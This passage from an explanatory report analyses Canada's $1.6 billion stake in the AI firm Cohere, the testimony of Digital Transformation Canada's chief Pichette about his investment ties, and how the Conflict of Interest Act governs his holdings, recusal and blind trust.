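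Schwarz has a second interest in Cohere because it was a major investor in Aleph Alpha, a German AI company. Cohere agreed in April 2026 to merge with Aleph Alpha, as Karadeglija (2026) notes in *Ottawa investing up to $1.6B in Canadian AI company Cohere*. The merger should expand Cohere's European business and give customers there an alternative to American and Chinese suppliers. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* that Cohere was in the final steps of the acquisition on the day of Carney's announcement and had bought Aisle, a Czech cybersecurity startup, earlier that month. Cohere is therefore becoming a partly European company, which fits Carney's aim of closer ties with Europe but makes "Canadian" a less exact description than it was in 2024.

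### How much of Cohere will Ottawa own?

If Cohere raises the full $7 billion and the government pays the full $1.6 billion, the government will supply about 23 per cent of the new money (1.6 ÷ 7). If it buys ordinary equity and the $35.7 billion valuation includes the new money, it will own about 4.5 per cent of the company (1.6 ÷ 35.7). If the valuation excludes the new money, the company will be worth $42.7 billion after the investment (35.7 + 7), and the government's stake will be about 3.7 per cent.

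The first reading seems more likely. McLauchlan noted that the Globe and Mail had reported in September on talks that would value Cohere at US$20 billion. *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence* (Chang, 2026) gives the $1.6 billion as about US$1.14 billion. At that rate, $35.7 billion is about US$25.4 billion, or about US$20.4 billion without the $7 billion of new money, which is close to the September figure. The terms could have changed after that report, so this is only a clue.

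The government will pay in stages, and later payments will buy less of the company if the share price has risen. Investors in private technology firms also usually get preferred shares, which entitle them to their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company sells for a low price. Two investors with 4.5 per cent each can therefore have very different amounts at risk, depending on the kind of shares they hold. Ottawa has not said which kind it is getting.

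### What Cohere promised

The fullest list of Cohere's commitments is in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). The company agreed to:

- keep its incorporation and headquarters in Canada;
- add at least 1,000 well-paid technical jobs in Canada by 2030;
- put at least $1.7 billion into new computing capacity in the country by the same year;
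- fund research partnerships in Canada and offer openings to students and new graduates;
- continue its work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal research body.

The first three are specific enough to check. The computing commitment alone is larger than the federal investment, though Cohere needs a lot of computing power and may have spent some of that money anyway. Cohere has separately said that it plans to invest $4 billion in research and infrastructure by the end of 2031 (Trinh, 2026, *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI*).

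The government did not say that a Canadian company must own or operate the new computing infrastructure, so Cohere could apparently meet the target with another American partner. Cooper's complaint about CoreWeave would then apply to a sum seven times as large.

Four days after the announcement, *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment* (McIntyre, 2026) reported that CDEV had declined to disclose the terms. The size of the stake and any influence over the company's decisions were therefore still officially unknown. The government has promised regular reporting on Cohere's progress, but the milestones for each payment and the penalties for missing them are also unclear. Some confidentiality is normal in a private financing, because companies want to keep their terms from competitors. It is harder to defend when the investor is spending public money and has offered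 the conditions as a reason to approve of the deal.

### The case for investing

Carney's main argument was about control over data. Customers can run Cohere's software on their own computers, so a hospital or tax agency can use AI without sending its records to a foreign supplier. Solomon had told the ethics committee earlier in the year that only the United States, China, France and Canada had companies building large language models. He left out Germany, where Aleph Alpha had trained such models, but few companies build them, and most of the leading ones are American or Chinese. A government that depends on foreign suppliers can do little if they raise prices or another government tells them to cut off service.

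This is a strong argument for having a Canadian supplier but a weaker one for owning shares in it. Ottawa could get the same control over its data by buying the software. Owning shares would help if Cohere might otherwise run short of money, leave the country or sell itself to a foreign company. But a stake of 4 or 5 per cent could not normally stop a sale, and the government can already block foreign takeovers that threaten national security. The commitments that came with the investment probably matter more for this purpose than the shares.

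The other argument is that shares gain value if Cohere does, whereas earlier support gave taxpayers at best a partial repayment, however well the company did. If Ottawa held 4.5 per cent and Cohere doubled in value without issuing more shares, the stake would be worth $3.2 billion, but if Cohere failed, Ottawa could lose the full $1.6 billion. The company told Trinh that its customer base had grown twentyfold in a year, to 300, and its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called it the largest AI company outside the United States and China. But the government is paying roughly three times as much per share as the Business Development Bank paid thirteen months earlier.

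Private investors are buying in the same round, which gives some assurance that the price is reasonable. But several of them have other reasons to want Cohere to grow. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies need, Bell is a Cohere customer, and Schwarz had its investment in Aleph Alpha to protect. Inovia already owned shares, which look more valuable at a high valuation. An investor with none of these interests might have offered less.

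### Why does Cohere need public money?

Adam Chambers, a Conservative MP from Ontario, welcomed Cohere's growth but questioned why the company needed the government as a shareholder to succeed. If the terms were good for investors, he argued, Canada's large pension funds and private technology investors should have been willing to supply the money. "So what's the gap the government was trying to fill in this case?" he asked in McIntyre's November report. He said he needed more information to judge whether the deal was good for taxpayers.

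Champagne, now the finance minister, gave the government's general answer the same day at the Canadian Club of Ottawa. He called Cohere "a poster child of what you want to do" and said that other countries had supported their own AI champions. He said that "scale matters" in industries with strategic value and that the state has to help companies reach it (Riehl, 2026, *Finance Minister calls Cohere the "poster child" for government investment*). He expected the state to become more involved in such investments. Solomon had also said that the Cohere deal would not be the last.

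This does not quite answer Chambers. Scale may well matter, but Cohere was seeking up to $5.4 billion from other investors in the same round, and Champagne did not say that the company would have struggled to raise the rest. A better reply would be that private investors had no reason to demand jobs and a headquarters in Canada, and that Ottawa obtained these promises by offering money it expects to get back. Whether that was a good bargain depends on how firmly the promises bind Cohere, which the undisclosed terms would show.

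Some critics of this deal accept the idea of public investment. Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of BlackBerry maker Research In Motion, argued that the deal undermined the case for strategic government investment, Riehl reported.

### What do taxpayers get?

Leslyn Lewis, the Conservative AI critic, asked in a statement what ownership stake Canadians would have in Cohere and what say they would have in its direction. She also asked what guaranteed that its technology and operations would stay in Canada, and what would happen if the company were sold or broke its promises. Lewis said the Conservatives would press for "clear terms, measurable benefits and accountability for every taxpayer dollar".

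The government can point to the commitments and the staged payments. Carney also said that "all Canadians will have a share" in Cohere's success. Staged payments are a useful safeguard because Ottawa could hold back later instalments if Cohere fell behind. But the targets for jobs and computing aren't due until 2030. If Cohere receives the last payment in 2028, for example, the government will have much less leverage in the two years before the deadline.

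A promise to keep the headquarters in Canada also does not fully answer Lewis's question about technology and operations. A company can keep its head office in Toronto while moving research or patents elsewhere, and Cohere will have many more employees in Europe after the merger. The 1,000 new jobs would partly offset this. The government's announcement did not mention patents or what would happen in a sale.

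The investment also gives Ottawa interests that can conflict, because it wants to buy good software at a low price but, as a shareholder, will gain when Cohere sells more software at a high price. Coveo and other Canadian suppliers will be competing for federal contracts against a company the government partly owns. DTC has to manage this conflict whoever runs it, and Pichette arrived with a similar private conflict of his own.

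## What did MPs ask, and what did he answer?

Pichette appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates on Thursday, 19 November 2026, three weeks after Carney announced the investment in Cohere. Conservative MPs asked whether he stood to gain from federal support for the company. He said that he had cut his ties to Cohere and resigned from Inovia, that a blind trust would soon hold his remaining Inovia investments, and that DTC's chief operating officer would handle decisions about Cohere. Most of what he said fits the known facts. The main exception is his statement that he had no idea whether Inovia was still invested in Cohere.

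The two main accounts of the hearing are McIntyre's report for The Logic and *Canada's 'digital transformation' chief took job for $1 a year* (2026), a Canadian Press wire story that CP24 carried. Both mostly paraphrase Pichette. The authoritative source for his exact words is the committee's Evidence, which the House of Commons' *OGGO Committee Meeting* describes as an "edited and revised transcript" of what people say at a meeting.

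### Why did this committee call him?

The operations committee examines what the government spends on running itself, including federal IT. Earlier in 2026, its members questioned officials from Shared Services Canada about the department's annual funding request. According to the House of Commons transcript, the department's chief financial officer, Scott Davis, cited the chatbot CANChat as a key example of its work with new technology. DTC has since absorbed the department, so DTC's chief executive would probably have appeared before the committee eventually, regardless of his investments.

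The Conservatives had been asking about Cohere for months, and the Cohere deal gave them a more pressing reason to question Pichette. In February, Michael Cooper pressed the AI minister at the ethics committee about the $240 million for Cohere's data centre, according to openparliament.ca. By November, the government had hired one of Cohere's directors and agreed to buy shares in the company, and the Conservatives were asking who would profit.

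House rules reserve the chair of this committee for the official opposition, and the Conservative MP Kelly McCauley held it in December 2025. The chair can steer a meeting but votes only to break a tie. A party that wants to summon a witness or order documents therefore needs a majority of the members.

### What can the committee compel?

The committee can send for "persons, papers and records". It normally invites witnesses and issues a summons only if someone refuses. If the person still won't come, or comes but won't answer, the committee can only report the matter to the full House, which can find the person in contempt.

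The House occasionally uses this power. In April 2024 it called Kristian Firth to the bar of the chamber for failing to answer questions from this same committee. The Speaker reprimanded him, and MPs questioned him. Firth was a partner in GC Strategies, a small firm that had won federal work on the ArriveCAN border app. The House had not called a private citizen to the bar in more than a century.

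Witnesses usually testify without swearing an oath, but deliberately misleading a committee can also be contempt of Parliament. Courts cannot use the testimony against the witness. Pichette therefore had good reason to be truthful, and MPs can call him back if he breaks a promise he made to them. But the committee cannot make him sell an investment or remove him from his job. The Ethics Commissioner, not the committee, decides whether he has broken the conflict-of-interest law.

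Committees often find it harder to get documents than witnesses. A motion of 20 October 2025 required the government to hand over papers about its contracts with the carmaker Stellantis. On 4 December the committee was still studying the government's response, according to the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025). The deputy minister of the industry department (ISED) appeared five days later. ISED's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates* (2025) lists questions that officials expected and had prepared to answer, including whether Stellantis had agreed to the redactions, whether the department had simply accepted everything the company wanted to hide, and why the department had blacked out provincial funding.

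Seven weeks after the motion, the argument was still about what the government had removed. MPs who tried to get the terms of the Cohere deal would probably face a similar fight, since the federal corporation that negotiated it has already declined to disclose them. Records of Pichette's holdings raise privacy concerns as well as commercial ones.

### Does he stand to gain?

Pichette told MPs that he left Cohere's board when he took the government job and had not been in contact with the company since. The Canadian Press quoted him as saying he had "cut all ties" with it and was working closely with the Ethics Commissioner.

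His departure from the board is easy to believe, because Inovia had told BetaKit in September that he had given up all his board seats. His claim of no contact is much harder to check. The federal lobbying registry would help a little, since companies must report most arranged calls and meetings with senior officials, but not emails or chance conversations. The claim also covers only Pichette personally, and some of his staff presumably deal with Cohere regularly, because DTC inherited contracts with the company from Shared Services Canada.

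When Pichette said he had "cut all ties", he was referring to Cohere, not Inovia. He told the same meeting that he had resigned from Inovia but was still a "passive shareholder". If his interest is in a fund that owns Cohere shares, he gains when Cohere's value rises, even if he has no further contact with the company. Someone who heard only "cut all ties" would get the wrong idea of his finances. But he disclosed the shareholding himself, so it would be unfair to say he hid it.

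He then said that he had no visibility into his Inovia investments and, in McIntyre's paraphrase, no idea whether the firm was still invested in Cohere. This is the weakest of his answers. Inovia was on the list of investors in the financing that Cohere announced on 29 October, through which Ottawa was also buying its stake, and McIntyre reported the list that day. The deal was national news and concerned a company whose board Pichette had left the month before. It was also the main reason MPs were questioning him three weeks later.

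Inovia is very unlikely to have sold all its Cohere shares within three weeks of agreeing to buy more, since shares in private companies are hard to sell quickly. The answer could still be true in a narrow sense, because Cohere described a financing that it planned to complete, and an investor on the list could in theory withdraw or sell its older shares. Pichette may only have meant that Inovia no longer sends him information about what its funds hold. "I assume so, but I no longer see the details" would have been a better answer.

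Pichette said he had no involvement in Inovia's latest investment, which in context evidently meant its part in the October financing. That also fits poorly with his answer that he had no idea whether the firm was still an investor. An MP may have told him about the investment in the question, though, and paraphrase can make two careful statements sound more contradictory than they were. The transcript would help show whether the two answers conflict.

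MPs had good reason to care about what Pichette knew, because an official can't deliberately favour a holding he doesn't know he has. When he left Inovia, he knew it was a large investor in Cohere. Unless he heard that Inovia had sold its shares, it was sensible to assume it still had them.

Pichette told MPs that his Inovia investments were going into a blind trust "in the coming weeks". Until then, what he knew about them depended on his own restraint and on what Inovia chose to send him. Venture funds normally report to their investors every quarter on the companies they own. Pichette could have asked Inovia to stop sending him these reports, and his answer may mean that he did.

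### When did he learn of the investment talks?

Pichette's most important admission was probably that he knew in the summer of 2026, before he took the federal job, that Cohere and the government were discussing a possible investment. He therefore accepted the job knowing that Ottawa might soon own part of a company he helped direct.

He also seems to have stayed at Inovia until Digital Transformation Canada launched. *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) is dated 3 September, and Hemmadi (2026) described him that day as "currently a partner" at the firm. BetaKit reported his resignation a day later. He was therefore on the board of the company seeking the money during the summer talks, and a partner in a firm that owned part of it.

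Recruiting the head of a large agency usually takes time, so for at least part of that summer Pichette was probably discussing a senior federal job while Cohere was discussing a large federal investment. It is unclear when the government first approached him, so the length of the overlap is unknown, and there may have been hardly any.

An overlap would not show that anyone acted improperly. A federal corporation negotiated the investment and Carney chose Pichette for the job, so the people handling one may have had little to do with the other. Pichette admitted knowing about the talks, which is different from taking part in them. But a careful director would have told Cohere's board about the job offer and left the room when it discussed the government's money. A careful recruiter would have asked him about Cohere before making the offer. It is unclear whether any of this happened.

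His denial of any part in Inovia's latest investment is plausible. The financing became public eight weeks after he left, and existing investors often have a right to buy into later rounds, so Inovia's remaining partners could have decided without much debate. But the talks with Ottawa were already under way while he was a partner, and venture firms often spend months considering such an investment. When the government appointed him, BetaKit described Inovia as an investor in Cohere "via Pichette". If he was the partner most closely associated with Cohere, it would be a little surprising if nobody at Inovia had asked his opinion of the next round before he left. Inovia could clear this up by saying when it decided to invest.

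### Mazier's question about his advice

Dan Mazier, a Conservative MP from Manitoba, asked about the November 2025 submission in which Pichette urged Ottawa to make Cohere its national champion. Pichette was an Inovia partner when he gave that advice. The question concerned his judgment more than his current holdings, so he can't resolve it by resigning or putting his holdings in a trust, and he can't recuse himself from advice he has already given.

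He had a reasonable defence, since the government had asked him for such advice and ministers had already promised to support Cohere. It is harder for him to defend now running the agency best placed to carry out that advice. He can leave the Cohere contracts to a colleague, but he will still have a say in how far the government relies on Canadian AI suppliers, a policy he recommended when he had a financial reason to favour it.

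It is unclear how Pichette answered Mazier or what Liberal and Bloc Québécois members asked him. McIntyre attributes the questions about personal benefit to Conservative MPs, and The Canadian Press doesn't name any of the questioners. Liberal members would probably question a government appointee more gently, but their questions could still have drawn out useful facts, such as when he first spoke to the Ethics Commissioner.

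### What will the chief operating officer decide?

Pichette said government decisions involving Cohere would go to DTC's new chief operating officer. When a Cohere contract came up for renewal, the officer would decide whether to sign it, and Pichette would not be involved.

One such decision came due two weeks before the hearing, when the contract for the Cohere models in CANChat expired and someone had to renew it, replace it or let it lapse. Since the chief operating officer was new, it matters whether the officer had started by then and, if not, who dealt with Cohere in the meantime. The sum was small, but the contract would be an early test of whether the arrangement was working.

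The scope of the promise is also uncertain. McIntyre reports both that Pichette will stay out of government business involving Cohere and that he will leave decisions about the company to the officer. The first version is broader, because an executive who leaves the final decision to someone else can still read the briefing notes, attend the product demonstrations and tell colleagues what he thinks. If Pichette meant that version, he should do none of these things when Cohere is involved. A written description of the arrangement would settle which version he meant.

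The handover covers Cohere's sales to the government. It has little to do with the government's purchase of Cohere shares, because DTC did not negotiate that deal and presumably won't decide whether Cohere has earned each payment. This helps Pichette somewhat, since he is not in charge of the largest sum of public money going to the company. But the investment raises Cohere's value whoever manages the investment, and the value of his Inovia interest may rise as a result.

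### Question Period on 26 November

A week after the hearing, Conservative MPs raised Cohere in Question Period, the daily session in which MPs question ministers. Dale Smith, a journalist in the parliamentary press gallery, summarized the exchanges on the blog Routine Proceedings.

Gabriel Hardy opened for the Conservatives by alleging that Carney had a conflict of interest involving the satellite company Telesat, then said there were others, including one involving Cohere. Jill McKnight replied that Cohere would create jobs in Canada, according to Smith (2026), in *QP*. Andrew Lawton raised Cohere again in the second round. John Zerucelli accused Lawton of looking for social media clips, and Taleeb Noormohamed said that Canadians wanted to back Canadian champions. Jeremy Patzer asked similar questions, and Corey Hogan answered that the Conservatives just wanted to oppose.

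As Smith summarizes them, none of these replies addresses a conflict of interest. Job creation is a reason to invest in Cohere, but it doesn't affect whether an official might profit from the investment. The government could have given better answers, such as the handover to the chief operating officer and Pichette's work with the Ethics Commissioner.

The Conservatives' questions may not have been about Pichette, since Smith's summary doesn't mention him and Hardy was listing the prime minister's alleged conflicts. If so, the party had moved within a week from Pichette, an agency head with a known interest in a Cohere investor, to a broader attack on Carney. That makes political sense because Carney is the bigger target, but the questions about Pichette's holdings are easier to investigate and probably more useful to the public.

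Smith described the conflicts as "perceived (or otherwise invented)" and thought the Conservatives had turned to them after losing a vote on immigration. He may well be right about their motives, but Pichette himself confirmed the most important facts. The Bloc spent its questions that day on the government's powers to expropriate land for the Alto high-speed rail line.

### What had changed by early December?

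It is unclear whether any MP has filed a complaint about Pichette with the Ethics Commissioner, or whether the committee has ordered documents about his ties to Cohere. Pichette said he was working closely with the commissioner, whose office routinely advises new appointees on what to do with their assets. His statement does not mean that he was under investigation or that the commissioner had approved his arrangements.

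MPs will be able to raise the subject again when they debate the legislation to establish DTC formally, which the government introduced in the week of 30 November. The legislation is part of Bill C-43, which was still before the House on 3 December, according to Blake (2026), in *Ottawa Taps Wealthsimple's Tech Chief to Fix Federal Digital Services*. Members could ask how the agency handles its executives' investments, or propose amendments that would require it to publish their recusals.

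An executive hire DTC made that day shows why this might be worth doing. Diederik van Liere is joining as chief product and technology officer from Wealthsimple, where Pichette used to sit on the board. McLauchlan reported in *Feds hire Wealthsimple CTO for executive role at Digital Transformation Canada* (2026) that van Liere is giving up his day-to-day work at Wealthsimple but will remain at the company. Wealthsimple sells financial services mainly to individuals, so it is a much less likely federal supplier than Cohere, and the risk seems small. Still, the recusal Pichette described to MPs covered only Cohere, and Inovia has invested in many other technology companies.

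By 3 December, there was no sign that the blind trust was complete. McLauchlan repeated that day that any remaining interest in Inovia's funds would sit in one, but didn't say that it already did. Pichette had promised the trust "in the coming weeks" only two weeks earlier, so he wasn't yet late by his own timetable. But 13 weeks had passed since his appointment, and Inovia had described essentially the same plan on his second day in the job.

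Some delay is understandable. A trustee can take over a portfolio of listed shares fairly quickly, but an interest in a venture fund is harder to transfer because the fund's managers usually have to approve it. Those managers are Pichette's former partners, who presumably have no reason to refuse. The law also sets a deadline that applies regardless of what he told the committee.

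## What does Canadian law require of an official in his position?

Canada's *Conflict of Interest Act* (2006), which governs ministers, their staff and most cabinet appointees, gives an official in Pichette's position 120 days from appointment to sell certain investments or put them in a blind trust. Counting from 3 September 2026, the deadline is 1 January 2027. Pichette told MPs on day 77 that he was still setting up his trust, so he wasn't late. It is uncertain whether the Act requires a trust for an investment like his. The Act also sets no fine for an official who makes a decision while in a conflict of interest.

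### Does the Act cover him?

"Reporting public office holders" have the heaviest duties. Under section 2, these include ministers, most of their staff and anyone appointed to a full-time job by the Governor in Council (the Governor General acting on cabinet's advice). Agency heads commonly get their jobs this way, according to the Government of Canada's *Order in Council*.

Full-time appointees belong to the group whatever they earn, while part-time appointees belong only if they receive an annual salary and benefits. Pichette's $1 salary therefore makes no difference if he runs DTC full time, as the head of such a large agency presumably does. If he worked part time, lawyers could argue about whether $1 and a stipend amount to a salary and benefits.

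The Act very probably covers him, although there is a little more doubt about the form of his appointment. The Prime Minister announced it on 3 September without mentioning an order in council or a separate start date, and Parliament has yet to pass the bill that would formally establish DTC. But cabinet can add anyone to the group by order under section 62.2, so it could easily close any gap in his coverage. Pichette also told MPs that he was working closely with the Ethics Commissioner, who advises people subject to the Act.

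The law probably did not cover Pichette in November 2025, when he urged Ottawa to make Cohere its national champion. Even an unpaid adviser can be a reporting public office holder, but only if he holds a position in a minister's office or cabinet has approved his appointment. Members of the AI Strategy Task Force kept their outside jobs and don't appear to have met either condition. If they met neither, the commissioner could not treat Pichette's memo as a breach, however poor its disclosure was.

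### What counts as a conflict of interest?

Under section 4, officials are in a conflict when they use an official power that "provides an opportunity" to further their own private interests or those of relatives or friends, or to improperly further anyone else's. Nobody has to prove that the official made money or meant to. If Pichette signed a contract with Cohere while he had a share in a fund that owned part of the company, signing it would probably be enough to put him in a conflict.

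Guy Giorno, a lawyer who was chief of staff to former prime minister Stephen Harper, considers this opportunity test one of the best. He was a witness for the *Review of the Conflict of Interest Act*, which the House ethics committee published in April 2026.

Section 6 bars officials from taking part in a decision if they know, or reasonably should know, that it would put them in a conflict of interest. The words "reasonably should know" would weaken any defence based on Pichette's statement that he had no idea whether Inovia was still invested in Cohere.

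Section 9 bars officials from using their position to influence someone else's decision for private benefit. Pichette can hand Cohere's files to his chief operating officer, but he can't then tell the officer what to do with them. Section 8 bars officials from using confidential information they learn in office, also for private benefit. It does not cover a former director who brings a company's secrets into government.

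The definition of "private interest" in section 2 narrows these rules considerably. Officials have no private interest in a decision "of general application", or in one that affects them "as one of a broad class of persons". Without some exclusion of this kind, no minister who pays income tax could work on a tax cut.

For Pichette, renewing a Cohere contract is plainly a specific decision, and a policy of buying more Canadian technology is probably a general one. A DTC rule that departments use only language models from companies headquartered in Canada would be harder to classify. It would apply to every supplier, but Cohere would get most of the benefit and might get all of it at first. The Act doesn't define how broad a class must be, so the commissioner would have to decide.

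Duff Conacher of the advocacy group Democracy Watch told the ethics committee that 99 per cent of decisions by ministers and senior officials count as general. The figure is rhetorical and surely too high for an executive whose agency signs contracts with individual companies. But Conacher is right that officials can shape a whole market in which they have invested without breaking the Act. Andrew Stark, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, explained that the exclusion for general decisions began in the United States as a rule for legislators, and questioned whether it suits cabinet members. The same doubt applies to an agency head, who has much more control over the result than one legislator among hundreds.

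### What must he disclose, and when?

The deadlines in this table are counted from 3 September, on the assumption that Pichette's appointment took effect that day. If an order in council gave a later date, each deadline would be later by the same number of days.

| Duty | Section | Time allowed | Date for Pichette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave directorships, outside jobs and active partnerships | 15 | None | 3 September 2026 |
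| Send the commissioner a confidential report | 22 | 60 days | 2 November 2026 |
| Sell controlled assets or place them in a blind trust | 27 | 120 days | 1 January 2027 |
| Publicly declare assets that are neither controlled nor exempt | 25(2) | 120 days | 1 January 2027 |
| Sign a summary statement of what he divested and how | 26 | 120 days | 1 January 2027 |
| Publicly declare a recusal | 25(1) | 60 days after the recusal | Depends on the recusal |

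New Year's Day is a public holiday, so he may in practice have one more day.

Section 15 bars an official from serving as a company director, managing a business, working as a paid consultant or being an "active partner" in a partnership, though the commissioner may allow a seat on a charity's board. Pichette seems to have dealt with his outside roles promptly, since Inovia told BetaKit by 4 September that he had resigned and left his boards. Because the ban covers only *active* partners, an official can in principle keep money in a partnership that other people run. Pichette's description of himself as a "passive shareholder" fits that distinction, but other sections determine whether he may keep the investment.

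The confidential report must describe all his assets and estimate their value. It must also cover his debts, his income for the year before and the year after his appointment, and his outside roles over the previous two years. He must list benefits that he, or any partnership or private corporation in which he has an interest, will get from public contracts in the coming year. If he owned Cohere shares directly, he would have to include benefits from Cohere's sales to federal departments. It is less clear that he would have to if he had only a share in an Inovia fund, because the fund itself sells nothing to the government.

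This report was due 17 days before the hearing. If Pichette filed it on time, the commissioner already knew what Pichette owned and roughly what it was worth when Pichette told MPs he had no visibility into his Inovia investments. To value an interest in a venture fund, he would normally need one of the firm's reports to investors. Even a report from before he left the firm would probably have named Cohere if the fund owned its shares.

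Officials must also report any material change within 30 days. Cohere's October financing may have been one, because it came at roughly three times the company's 2025 valuation and the confidential report has to include values. If Pichette had already filed his report by 29 October and the value of his interest rose with Cohere's price, he would have had until 28 November to update the report. It is debatable whether a higher price alone is a "material" change.

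The public sees much less than the commissioner does, because the public registry that the commissioner keeps under section 51 contains the declarations and summary statements but not the confidential reports. Most of what Pichette has to publish isn't due until 1 January, so an entry that didn't mention Inovia in early December would not be evidence of a breach.

### Is a blind trust compulsory for him?

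An official must sell an asset or put it in a trust only if it is a "controlled asset". Section 20 of the Conflict of Interest Act defines this as any asset whose value a government decision or policy could affect, even indirectly. Its examples include publicly traded shares, bonds, stock options and speculative holdings of commodities. Homes, cars, bank deposits and pensions are exempt. Shares in private companies are on neither list.

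The Office of the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner's *Categories of Assets* partly fills this gap. Under that guidance, shares in a private company are controlled if the company itself holds controlled assets. If it doesn't, the official has to declare the shares publicly but can normally keep them. The treatment of Pichette's interest therefore depends on its form:

- **Cohere shares.** He could keep these after declaring them, unless Cohere holds controlled assets. A company that has just raised a lot of money may well keep some of it in bonds, so a literal reading could make its shares controlled.
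- **Cohere stock options.** These are controlled.
- **Shares in Inovia.** These are controlled if the firm holds, for example, listed shares or warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price).
- **A stake in an Inovia fund.** Venture funds are usually limited partnerships, which are exempt only if everything they own is exempt. A fund that owns company shares fails that test, so the stake is either controlled or declarable.
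- **Carried interest.** This could fall under "rights and similar instruments", which are controlled. Pichette could try to argue that it is money owed by a former employer or partner, which is exempt, but a firm owes no carried interest until its fund makes enough profit.

Under the guidance, an official with a large holding in one publicly traded bank must sell it or put it in a trust, while an official with shares in a private startup may be able to keep them, even if the official's own agency could become the startup's biggest customer. The general definition in section 20 seems to call for stricter treatment, because Ottawa is buying both Cohere's shares and its software, so government decisions can affect the company's value.

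Pichette's Inovia interest is more likely than not a controlled asset, in which case he must sell it or put it in a trust by the deadline. If it is only declarable, he must name it publicly by the same date, and the commissioner could still order him to divest it. The commissioner's office may exempt officials who aren't ministers if they have less than $60,000 in controlled assets.

The trust doesn't settle what the law required of Pichette. Inovia mentioned it the day after the government announced his appointment, which would have left the commissioner very little time to review his assets. Pichette may have offered a trust as a precaution, or the government may have asked for one before hiring him.

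### How does a blind trust work?

Pichette would transfer legal ownership of the investments to the trustee, who can be a public trustee, a trust or investment company, or an individual who does this work professionally. The commissioner must be satisfied that the trustee is independent of Pichette.

He could give the trustee general written instructions about how much risk to take, if the commissioner approved them first. The instructions can't refer to particular industries, so he could not tell the trustee to keep investments in AI companies or to sell them, even to remove the conflict.

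The trustee may tell him the trust's total value and the figures he needs for his taxes, but not what the trust owns or trades, according to the Office of the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner's *Divestment of Assets and Blind Trusts*. He can still receive income from the trust and add or withdraw money. The trustee reports the trust's contents and value to the commissioner every year. The government may reimburse reasonable legal and administrative costs.

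The trust agreement must list the assets placed in the trust, so he will know what it held on the first day. The trust lasts until he leaves office or the assets run out, and the trustee then returns whatever remains. Federal officials may not use a looser arrangement, the blind management agreement, although Quebec permits it.

### Recusal and screens

The duty to recuse applies from the first day in office, whether or not a trust is in place. Under section 21, officials must stay out of any discussion, decision, debate or vote that would put them in a conflict of interest. If Pichette handed over only the final decisions about Cohere and kept attending meetings about it, that would therefore not be enough.

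Officials must publicly declare each recusal within 60 days, with enough detail to identify the conflict they avoided. The contract for Cohere's models in CANChat ended on 5 November. If Pichette recused himself from a decision about it that day, his declaration would be due by 4 January. The declaration must leave out details that could harm commercial interests, cabinet secrecy or national security, so it might not contain much about the contract.

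Under a conflict-of-interest screen, a colleague intercepts files on a given company and sends them to someone else, ideally before the official sees them. The Act does not mention screens. The commissioner relies on section 29, a general power to determine "appropriate measures" for each official, and told MPs in September 2025 that a screen was one measure "we came up with", according to openparliament.ca.

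Pichette's arrangement with his chief operating officer sounds like a screen, but it is unclear whether the commissioner approved it or anyone wrote it down. If a colleague diverts every Cohere file, Pichette may never have to recuse himself, and he would arguably have nothing to declare. A screen that works perfectly could therefore leave less of a public record than a series of recusals. But if the commissioner ordered him to recuse himself from a matter, his summary statement would have to describe the matter and how the recusal would work.

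### What could he do after leaving?

For a year after leaving office, Pichette could not work for, contract with or join the board of any organization with which he had "direct and significant official dealings" in his final year. He also could not lobby departments with which he had such dealings. The commissioner can shorten or waive these limits if the public interest favours it.

The one-year ban on joining Cohere won't apply if he avoids all official dealings with the company, so he could in principle return to its board the day after he leaves DTC. The same goes for Inovia.

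He could also never switch sides on a specific negotiation or transaction in which he had acted for or advised the government, use confidential government information to advise a client or employer, or take improper advantage of his former office. While still at DTC, he would have to disclose any firm job offer to the commissioner within seven days. The Lobbying Act bars many former senior officials from lobbying for five years.

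### What can the commissioner do about a breach?

Any MP or senator with reasonable grounds to suspect a breach can ask the commissioner in writing to examine it. The commissioner can refuse only if the request is frivolous, vexatious or in bad faith, though he may later discontinue the examination. He can also start an examination himself. He can privately summon witnesses and demand documents, and he must publish a report on every request from a parliamentarian, even one he rejects. A Conservative MP who wanted to know exactly what Pichette owns would probably learn more by requesting an examination than by questioning him in committee, although the commissioner might keep some of the answer confidential.

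The commissioner can order an official to sell an asset, recuse themselves or take another step to comply. *Compliance Orders*, from the Office of the Conflict of Interest and Ethics Commissioner, gives the example of an order to stop trying to influence a decision. Courts can review these orders only on narrow grounds.

The maximum fine under section 52 of the Conflict of Interest Act is $500, and it applies only to administrative failures such as a late confidential report, a missing declaration or a failure to send proof of a sale or trust. There is no fine for taking part in a decision while in a conflict, misusing confidential information or failing to recuse oneself. Section 63 also rules out prosecution under the Criminal Code's general offence of disobeying a federal statute.

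For a wealthy official, the serious penalties are bad publicity and losing the job. Section 19 makes compliance a condition of appointment, so a finding against Pichette could justify dismissing him. The commissioner can't dismiss him, so the decision would fall to the government of Carney, who chose him for the post.

### Proposals to change the Act

Parliament has made only minor amendments to the Act since it took effect in 2007, most recently in August 2024. The last full review ended in 2014 and led to no reforms. In the latest review, the ethics committee heard 23 witnesses between September and December 2025 and made 20 recommendations in April 2026. The committee's Liberal members dissented. Its members also included Michael Cooper and Gabriel Hardy, who have both attacked the government over Cohere.

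Much of the review concerned Carney, a former chair of Brookfield Asset Management, and many of the proposals would not affect Pichette. The committee wanted prime ministers to sell their controlled assets within 60 days, without the option of a trust. It wanted to narrow the exclusion for general decisions, but only for prime ministers, ministers and parliamentary secretaries. It also proposed written logs of the matters that a screen catches, but only for ministers and the prime minister. Such a log could be just as useful for an agency head with a large purchasing budget.

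The proposal most relevant to Pichette would extend the ban on controlled assets to those an official holds indirectly, through partnerships, trusts or holding companies. Two former commissioners, Mary Dawson and Mario Dion, had already asked for this in 2013 and 2018. The change would make it harder to avoid the ban by holding assets through a fund, but it would not fully settle his case, because Parliament would still have to make clear that shares in a private company like Cohere are controlled assets.

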